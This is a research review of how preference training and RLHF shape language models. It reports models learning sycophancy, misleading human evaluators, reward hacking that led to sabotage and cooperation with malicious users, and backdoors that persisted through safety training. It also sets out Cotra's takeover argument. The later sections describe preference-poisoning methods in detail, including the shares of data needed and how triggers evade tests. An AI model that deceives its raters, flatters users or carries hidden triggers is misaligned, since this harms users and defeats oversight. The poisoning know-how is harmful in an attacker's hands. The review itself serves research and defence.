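Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two standard datasets. Most of the resulting shifts were small, but some were too large to support their description of the effect as minimal. On climate change, PPO raised supportive answers by 20 points, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, raised them by 27. They argue more convincingly that most shifts were small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually express similar opinions and differ in length, tone or wording.

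Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. When they marked the supportive answer as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. Lowering β made PPO shift opinions more. Preference training can evidently change the opinions a model expresses when the data contain a clear contrast, but ordinary preference data seldom contain one. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and others that found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini, whose safety behaviour came mostly from SFT.

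Post-training also affects whose claims a model repeats. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) measured how often models followed a user's assertion relative to a document's. In the Llama family, the ratio fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 after it, so the models went from favouring users to favouring documents. In Qwen3 it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. The change goes beyond tone, but the comparison covers all of post-training and so doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Experiments that teach false facts through dishonest feedback test more directly whether preference training can change a model's knowledge.

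### Behaviour that researchers planted

If a bad behaviour never appears during safety training, the training has nothing to correct. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this by training models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular trigger, then putting them through safety training. In one case, the trigger made the model write code with security holes. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive SFT, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

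The RLHF objective helps to explain the result because it averages over the training prompts. If none of them contains the trigger, a model with the backdoor scores exactly as well as one without it. The backdoor might still fade as a side effect of training on other prompts, but *Sleeper Agents* shows that developers can't rely on this.

An experiment of this kind assumes that a hidden behaviour exists and tests whether it can be removed. Because the researchers know exactly what to look for afterwards, it can show that a standard method fails on at least one kind of hidden behaviour. It can't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar, or whether a behaviour that arose naturally would be as persistent. A narrow trigger deliberately trained into a model may be easy to keep separate from its everyday behaviour, whereas a bad habit that arose naturally might show up in many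 situations and be easier to catch. It might also be bound up with useful skills and be harder to remove.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a more natural case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks.

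The researchers still made this result more likely by supplying the hints and choosing environments that the model could exploit, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would happen in normal training. But the sabotage was a by-product, and nobody designed a trigger for it. Switching from chatting to working with tools was enough to change the model's behaviour from good to bad. Using more varied prompts in RLHF reduced the problem, which fits the idea that safety training mostly corrects behaviour in the situations it covers. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also reduced the problem, as the persona account would predict.

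### Three meanings of "shallow"

A change can be shallow because it affects few tokens, because it alters the parameters only slightly, or because later training easily reverses it. These properties often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

In Qi and colleagues' repaired model, safety training reached far into the answer. Further training on harmful examples could still undo it, though in several cases less completely than before the repair.

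Small changes to a model's parameters can have large effects on its behaviour. DPO more than halved the toxicity of Lee and colleagues' model while barely changing any of its parameters. Bhatia and colleagues cite a study by Mukherjee and others suggesting that preference training may affect only small subnetworks rather than the whole model.

How easily later training can reverse a change depends on what that training contains. Training on a few harmful examples targets refusals directly and can remove them within a few updates. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were also trained in after pretraining, but they survived much more extensive safety training that never triggered them.

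## Studies of the people who give the preferences

Bhatia and colleagues showed in experiments on opinions that what preference training can teach depends on the contrasts in the labels. Those contrasts come from people doing a job, with instructions to follow and limited time.

### Who the raters are and what they are told

Nineteen of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors answered a survey about themselves. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Three-quarters were under 35, nine in ten had a degree, and 17 of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair. In hiring contractors, the team used a rough threshold of 75% agreement with the researchers' own judgements.

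For the final evaluation, the team told raters to settle borderline cases by choosing the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. Raters could not see why a customer wanted an answer, and some ran prompts in other languages through a translation service. To save money, the team usually had only one person judge each comparison.

Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that Anthropic chose its crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. The company did not filter them by agreement, and it mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Its researchers and crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

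Many developers now buy labels from vendors. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor first agree on a long document of instructions and corner cases, and a buyer who wants experts in mathematics or coding has to book them weeks ahead. Raters often rate each pair of responses on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The scale may have five points, which allows a tie, or eight, which doesn't. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training, which discards how strongly the rater preferred one response.

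### What 73% agreement allows

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Experienced professionals also disagreed when they compared finished work from their own occupations for OpenAI's GDPval (2025). They agreed about 71% of the time, though differences in task and scoring make this figure only loosely comparable with InstructGPT's.

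InstructGPT's reward model matched 72.4% of raters' choices, which looks like the best anyone could do. It may not be. Suppose that a share m of raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair. Two raters picked at random then agree with probability:

m² + (1 − m)²

A perfect reward model always scores the more popular answer higher, so its accuracy against a random rater is the share of raters who prefer that answer. If every pair were equally contentious, 72.6% agreement between raters would mean that about 84% of them preferred the more popular answer on each pair, and a perfect model's accuracy would be about 84%. But if raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 72.6% of the time, and a perfect model's accuracy would be only 72.6%. Real data fall between these extremes, so the reward model was somewhere between perfect and 11 points short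 of perfect. Measuring the gap would take several labels for each pair.

The ceiling also depends on what the test counts as the right answer. In the equally contentious case, a perfect reward model would match the majority verdict of five raters about 97% of the time. Accuracy well above 73% on a benchmark with carefully checked labels therefore does not prove that a reward model judges better than people do.

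More labels average out random disagreement, but not a bias that most raters share.

### Length and confidence

Several training experiments have found that raters prefer long answers. In 2024, the LMArena team estimated the size of this preference by adding answer length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula that ranks the site's models. Being one standard deviation longer than its rival raised an answer's log-odds of winning by about 0.25, enough to move its chance in an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. Headings, lists and bold type had much smaller effects. The preference for length is only partly a bias, because a longer answer may also contain more of what the voter wanted.

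In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found mistakes in 52% of the answers. Participants in their small user study still preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, citing its thoroughness and polished style. They overlooked the mistakes in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

A confident tone can hide errors too. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo prompted models to write more or less assertively and had crowd workers mark the mistakes. The workers reported fewer factual errors in assertive text than it contained. Lambert also lists "prefix bias", in which the opening of an answer has a disproportionate effect on the choice. If a reward model learned this bias, a policy trained against it would be even more likely to concentrate its changes in the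 first few tokens.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in labels that already existed. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well each matched the user's views. They then predicted the rater's choice from the features:

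P(a beats b) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer shows more of the feature, and α is the weight estimated for that feature from the data. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about the same share as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

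However, agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault, and the formula does not distinguish this from agreeing with someone who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by using a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of test cases.

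| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to what is now LMArena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This is close to what Sharma and colleagues found using a different method. Some of the preference is reasonable. When the user had made a correct factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

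The datasets differ when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the answer that disagreed with the user. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on replies to their own questions, so the large gap there fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. But HH-RLHF's crowd workers wrote their own side of the conversation too, so the conjecture can't fully explain the difference. The prompts, models and instructions also differed, and the analysis doesn't control for other qualities, such as clarity, that may correlate with agreement.

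These biases are small, but a weak KL penalty can turn a slight lean in the labels into a strong habit.

Raters can also reward a false answer because they cannot tell that it is false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies in which the assistant either agreed with the user or corrected the mistake. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation for 95% of misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

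Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair. They mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, so recruiting raters with no personal stake in the question would not have fixed this, though letting them look things up might have.

The same team found that two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning: giving flattering feedback on arguments and going along with users who credited a poem to the wrong poet. Both were present before that stage, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

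### What flattery does to the people who receive it

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how the agreement people like from chatbots affects their judgement, using two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people.

In the first study, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the second study, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

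The sycophantic replies made people more confident that they were in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. People were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. They still rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects varied little with personality, demographics or attitudes to AI.

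This result is awkward for anyone collecting labels, because attentive and sincere participants gave higher marks to the replies that had made their judgement worse. A quality check for careless raters would not have excluded them. But Cheng and colleagues measured only what people said they would do straight afterwards, and deliberately kept the real conflicts minor. Each person also saw only one kind of reply, whereas a rater would choose between the two.

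Sycophancy can also reduce people's trust in an assistant, as María Victoria Carro found in a randomised study in 2024. One possible reason for the difference is that people can notice when a chatbot agrees with a factual mistake, but have no way to tell when "you did the right thing" is undeserved.

### Learning to impress the rater

In 2017, OpenAI used human judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it looked to the raters as if it was grasping. Training reinforced whatever looked right from that angle, and nothing in the program represented a rater or an intention to fool one.

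Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extended this worry to much more capable systems in her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She argued that raters reward what looks good to them and will be mistaken on some tasks. A model that is always honest loses reward on those tasks, so training favours a model that understands its raters and does whatever they will score highly. Penalising the deceptions that raters catch doesn't reliably reverse this, because it also rewards deceiving them in ways they won't catch.

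Cotra's conclusion about takeover depends on further assumptions, including that the model understands its own situation well and that developers rely on fairly simple feedback. The narrower claim, that training on approval rewards making a good impression, assumes only that raters make predictable mistakes. The main doubt about this claim is whether training would produce deception in practice, since it can reinforce only what the policy tries, and the policy may find an honest answer much more easily than a successful deception.

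Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 robot work, accepted that people would eventually be unable to judge what AI systems do. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended the method as a first step. He argued that training on people's evaluations of behaviour is about the simplest approach that might work, so researchers should get it working and find out where it fails. He also argued that more ambitious schemes, in which AI systems help people to evaluate, need the same methods for learning from the resulting judgements.

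Cotra and Christiano agree about the flaw, but it is still uncertain whether help for raters will improve faster than models' ability to exploit raters' mistakes.

### A test on real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the problem already appears with ordinary methods. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. For each task, they had people judge answers to 250 questions from the models before and after training.

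For the reading task, 35 evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes to judge whether the answer was correct, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

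| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first setting, the evaluators did worse than chance after the training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. In each setting, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the training, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

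The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence than the original. It also kept its arguments consistent, while the original sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original study's code and found that the program cut each story to about 480 tokens during training, a small fraction of its length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score only how plausible an argument sounded. Because the policy usually had no way to find the right answer, it could learn only to be more persuasive.

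They reran the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with the full story for both models, a newer Llama model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. The original team replied that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes either, and that many developers' software truncates text in the same way.

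Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their rerun makes it hard to treat the original percentages as typical of RLHF, but it covered only one of the three settings. It also involved no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would still have fallen for the 28% of answers that remained wrong. In the programming experiment, the training program cut off about a third of the prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code. The reward came from two tests that the researchers picked to imitate human checking, not from human labels.

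When the reward can't be based on whether an answer is right, training makes the argument for it more convincing instead, and people under time pressure don't notice. Wen and colleagues found that a model rewarded for true correctness misled evaluators far less often. Developers therefore have good reason to give raters and reward models the source material, even if each label then takes longer and costs more.

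### AI help, invited and uninvited

Raters can also get help from other models. OpenAI trained one, CriticGPT, to point out bugs in ChatGPT's code, and reported in 2024 that people who used it did better than people without it 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues tested debate on the reading dataset that Wen's team used. Two models argued for opposite answers, and a human judge who couldn't read the story saw which of their quotations were genuine. The judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Wen and colleagues caution that researchers have seldom tried such methods on errors subtle enough to mislead.

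Grading criteria can be a source of sycophancy even when a model replaces the human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then used them to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Criteria that emphasised a value produced about three percentage points more unwarranted agreement than criteria that played it down. The team had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Among values chosen at random, some increased unwarranted agreement and others reduced it.

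Some crowd workers use language models without disclosing it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) gave 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a summarising task and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model to do it (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). Workers have more reason to cheat when writing a summary than when choosing the better of two answers, so the figure may not apply to comparisons. If raters do use a chatbot to compare answers, the developer collects the chatbot's judgements instead of human ones, including any bias towards longer or more agreeable answers that it learned from earlier raters.

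### Whose preferences count

InstructGPT's raters came mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The PRISM dataset (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was built to study how much the choice of raters matters. It links the profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, and it includes samples chosen to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. Different groups preferred different models, but they also chose to talk about different subjects, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in ratings came from taste and how much from the conversations themselves.

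Community Alignment raises the same difficulty. Its raters, who came from five countries, showed almost no general preference for agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative pools might reduce the reward for flattery. But these raters were also making a different kind of judgement, in a study about values instead of a contest between chatbots. To learn whether the pool or the task matters, researchers would have to give different groups the same pairs and the same instructions.

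### What a label is

Suppose 73 out of 100 raters prefer answer A. Whether the other 27 made a mistake depends on what the developer was asking them for. Coyne argues that developers seldom specify this, and he distinguishes three possibilities.

In the first model, which he calls extension, a rater stands in for the developer, who has no time to judge every case. The InstructGPT team followed this model fairly openly, writing that they were aligning the system to their own preferences as researchers. In the second, evidence, a rater supplies information the developer lacks about a fact or a community's views. In the third, authority, the raters' verdict counts because they represent the public, so the developer has a reason to follow it even while believing it wrong.

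| What a label is | Whom to hire | How to check the work | What to do with a 73–27 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's judgement, extended | People who judge as the developer would | Compare with the developer's own answers | Treat the 27 as errors |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters | Usually go with the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement | Keep the split, because it is the finding |
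| A vote with authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | Majority rule by default, perhaps with protection for minorities |

The choice changes what the reward model learns. If the developer records the split as a plain win for a, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, and only the limits of training stop it. If the developer records it as 0.73, the loss becomes:

loss = −0.73 log σ(gap) − 0.27 log σ(−gap)

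The loss is lowest when the reward gap between the two responses is about 1.0, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 73% preference. The first version produces a confident reward model, and the second produces one that reflects the disagreement among annotators.

Condorcet's jury theorem is a well-known justification for going with the majority on factual questions. If each of five raters independently has a 65% chance of being right, their majority is right about 76% of the time. If a persuasive falsehood lowers each rater's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 41% of the time. Adding more raters then makes the majority even less likely to be right, so a developer would need better-informed raters for the hardest misconceptions in Sharma's experiment.

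Coyne finds that some designs for collecting preferences undermine their own aims. The InstructGPT team selected raters who agreed with the researchers, but also asked them which cultural groups' sensitive topics they felt able to judge, which is useful only if raters know something the researchers don't. Raters told only to reward "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own views or their community's. Some of the 27% disagreement may come from raters applying different standards. Coyne also warns that a company could appear to share responsibility with its raters by advertising them as experts or representatives, while still overruling them whenever it liked.

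Coyne proposes collecting separate labels instead of one overall preference. He argues that a company can reasonably decide its chatbot's tone for itself, but should ask people with medical knowledge about a drug dose and a sample of the community about what is offensive. He thinks representatives of the public should decide whether a chatbot takes a position on a politically disputed subject. Separate labels cost more, and somebody still has to decide how much each should count when they conflict. Coyne answers that the same three readings apply to that decision too, which is consistent but doesn't settle it.

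How the raters' role is understood also limits how a developer can guard against dishonest raters. Dropping people who often disagree with the rest is sensible if raters are standing in for the developer, but if they are there to represent the public, it removes the minority views that the developer hired them to supply.

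## Experiments in poisoning preference data

A rater who deliberately marks the worse answer as better leaves the same record as one who makes a mistake or has unusual tastes. Raters often disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, so a modest number of dishonest labels doesn't stand out. Researchers measure the effect of such labels by planting them in the data, training a model on it and testing the model. Planting these labels is called preference poisoning, and its usual aim is to create a backdoor, which ordinary tests miss because the testers don't know the trigger.

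What an attacker can achieve depends mostly on which part of the process they control. A paid rater may write prompts as well as label the answers. A user can only talk to the finished product and vote on its replies. A data supplier may decide which pairs the developer gets without writing or labelling anything.

### A dishonest rater

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who both writes prompts and labels the answers, as Anthropic's crowd workers did. They took the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, about 42,500 conversations, added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters using SFT, reward modelling and PPO.

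The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut its accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, averaged over the two model sizes. Accuracy below 50% means the model scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. With 5% poisoned, accuracy fell to about 28%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed near 75% throughout, so a developer who checked the reward model on ordinary held-out pairs would not have detected the poisoning.

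Getting the backdoor into the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor appeared in both model sizes only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the data, or about 2,100 conversations.

The gap exists because the attacker has less control over what the model learns to write in classic RLHF than in SFT. A poisoned SFT example contains the words that the model learns to write. In classic RLHF, the dishonest labels train only the reward model, and the policy then writes its own answers, which the attacker neither chooses nor labels. A harmful answer becomes more likely only if the policy happens to write one in reply to a triggered prompt and the reward model scores it above the alternatives.

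Both conditions are hard to meet with little poisoned data. If the policy initially answers 2% of triggered prompts harmfully, one pass over 212 such prompts produces about four harmful answers to learn from, and the reward model scores the harmful answer higher in only 56% of pairs. With 2,100 prompts, there are about 42 harmful answers, and the reward model scores the harmful answer higher in 72% of pairs. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some dishonest labels because it already has to handle honest disagreement.

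Two passes of PPO over data with 3% poison planted a backdoor, but a weaker one than a single pass at 5%, even though the policy saw more triggered prompts. An attacker who poisoned only conversations about a single harmful topic also succeeded with 3%, though the effect spread little to other topics.

Reinforcement learning also made the backdoor more general once the model had learned it. The PPO models extended the behaviour to new prompts and topics, while models trained only with SFT on the same poisoned data did not.

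The experiment favoured the attacker by assuming that nobody checked the labels and that the attacker's prompts came up again during PPO. InstructGPT's developers used a separate set of prompts for reinforcement learning. A trigger known only to one rater might never occur in such a set, and a backdoor in the reward model would then have no effect on the language model.

### Smaller shares, with and without a reward model

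DPO uses each preference label directly in the policy's loss, so a poisoned label raises the probability of the harmful answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues reported in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment? Maybe more so than you think* (2024) that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to produce harmful behaviour under DPO, while PPO required at least 4%. To reach 0.5%, they poisoned the pairs that would influence training most, and choosing those pairs takes more knowledge than an ordinary rater has.

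PoisonBench, which Fu and colleagues published the same year, tested the effect of poisoned preference data on 21 models. The effect grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data, and larger models were not reliably safer. Because the effect grows gradually, there is no obvious threshold below which a developer can ignore poisoning.

A more direct comparison shows a smaller gap between the two methods. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% or 10% of the same Anthropic data. Their triggers were any messages in a certain emotional tone, rather than a fixed word. They tested the model on violent requests in that tone, using wordings that had not appeared in training, and counted how often it gave a harmful answer. With 1% of the data poisoned, Google's Gemma 2B gave harmful answers to 62% of these requests after DPO and 57% after PPO. With 10% poisoned, the figures were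 76% and 69%.

The PPO result is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure. Even a fixed trigger like theirs worked 62% of the time in Dutta and colleagues' PPO runs with 1% of the data poisoned, though the experiments differed in several ways. Dutta and colleagues targeted only violent requests, and Rando and Tramèr had also found a single topic easier to poison. Dutta and colleagues used models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, which gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of inputs without a trigger. They also counted harmful answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr used average scores from a clean reward model, which can hide a change in a minority of answers. The 5% figure therefore applies to one set-up, and developers shouldn't treat it as a safety margin.

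### An ordinary user

Users have less control than raters, since they can't edit the training data or write the model's replies. But they can prompt the model until it produces the statement they want and then approve it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated this attack on Zephyr-7B, training it with KTO on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them poisoned. The goal was to make the model claim that an invented animal exists.

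| What the attacker wanted | Multiple-choice answers | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% → 65% | Almost no change |
| False financial news | 34% → 81% | Almost no change |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% insecure |

The multiple-choice figures overstate what a user would notice. Each question offered only the true answer and the planted one. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even with 2,000 poisoned items among 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned items among 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time.

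Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to make it accept a new claim that contradicts what it already knows. The theory of the ideal policy predicts much the same, because if two answers start with the same reward, the common one needs a smaller increase in reward than the rare one to become likely.

The model did learn the false claim when the researchers dropped the restriction on users and wrote the poisoned examples themselves. It then gave the false answer to 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open ones. So preference training can change what a model states as fact, but it is difficult for a user to get the right examples into the data.

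The effect was far weaker under DPO than under KTO. With the same data, the planted claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO and KTO results comparable, but the figures don't support this. Most of the case against user feedback depends on the KTO results.

The researchers repeated some of the work on a second 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, but did not test a commercial pipeline. A company might filter its users' votes, combine them with other data or use them only to find problems. One user would also struggle to supply a tenth of the feedback on a popular product, so the danger depends on whether a fixed number of votes still affects the model when mixed with millions of others.

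### Pairs with nothing wrong in them

Someone reading the poisoned pairs in any of these attacks could in principle see the problem. Work from 2026 shows that a dataset can pass on a trait that no single pair displays.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case, which involved no attacker. The study measured how often OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, abandoned a correct answer after the user insisted that it was wrong. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded giving in.

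The cause was who had written the answers. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's would be better. The large model also gave in to users 22.5 times as often. If one model, C, writes every preferred answer and another, R, writes every rejected one, the labels record only who wrote what. The odds that C wrote answer a and R wrote answer b, and not the reverse, are:

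( p_C(a) / p_R(a) ) ÷ ( p_C(b) / p_R(b) )

The Bradley-Terry model gives exactly these odds if the reward is:

r(y) = log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

The best-fitting reward therefore favours everything that distinguishes C from R, whether or not it improves the answers. A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on ordinary requests can make it behave like C in situations that the pairs don't cover.

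Three further results support this explanation. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase, because it lacks the contrast with R.

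An attacker could exploit this by selecting pairs without altering any. In 2026, Aden-Ali and others developed a method that selects existing pairs whose labels happen to agree with a chosen trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a model with 1 billion parameters to select 25,000 of 740,000 public preference pairs for sycophancy, and another 25,000 for hostility to humans. Five models trained with DPO on these selections showed more of the chosen trait than when trained on random pairs, even though four of the five were unrelated to the model that made the selection.

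The attacker in this case has to choose the entire training set, since the models were trained only on the selected pairs. Blank and colleagues also found the method hardly better than random selection when the pairs were written by the two Qwen models.

A supplier could give developers a reason to accept such a selection. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built training data that raised a model's benchmark score while planting a backdoor. The data did both in all 30 combinations they tried, with 2–10% of it poisoned, and the backdoor worked on at least 82% of new triggered inputs. They poisoned fine-tuning examples rather than preference pairs, but a developer looking for a better score could adopt either.

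### Traits carried by a judge

A language model that supplies the labels or scores can pass on a trait to the model trained on them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters write lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, picked the best and worst of every five lists. After training on these choices, the first model tended to prefer that animal, and reversing the labels made it like the animal less. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

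The researchers describe each comparison as carrying one bit of information, which is true of the label, but picking an ordered pair from five lists can convey up to 4.3 bits. The judge therefore influenced the data through its choice of lists as well as through the labels. The researchers also based the judge's choices on its exact probabilities for each list, which is a more sensitive method than asking it for a verdict.

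*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found a similar effect with GRPO, where the judge only scores what the student writes. Students with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters wrote made-up words or numbers, which judges with different favourite animals then scored. The students picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 48 planned settings. The mechanism is the same covariance that governs sycophancy. A trait grows if reinforcing the answers that the judge happens to score higher also moves the student towards that trait. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the scores that differed between two judges, the transfer disappeared.

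The shifts were very small, typically changing the odds between two animals by about 7%. The animal that students named changed in only two settings. Judges that favoured harsh or rude answers also affected how some students described themselves, by up to one percentage point. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family or had 8 billion parameters. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer uses a model to judge a copy of itself, as DeepSeek and Nvidia have done in some form. Nobody has shown a serious effect at that scale.

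### Rewards that a program checks

RLVR removes the human labels and the learned judge, but an attacker can still poison the problems. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned problems to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 on mathematics, science or programming, and did not change the checking program. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training raised the share of triggered requests that the models answered harmfully from 9–25% to 60–76%. Their test scores and their behaviour without the trigger stayed close to those of models trained on clean problems.

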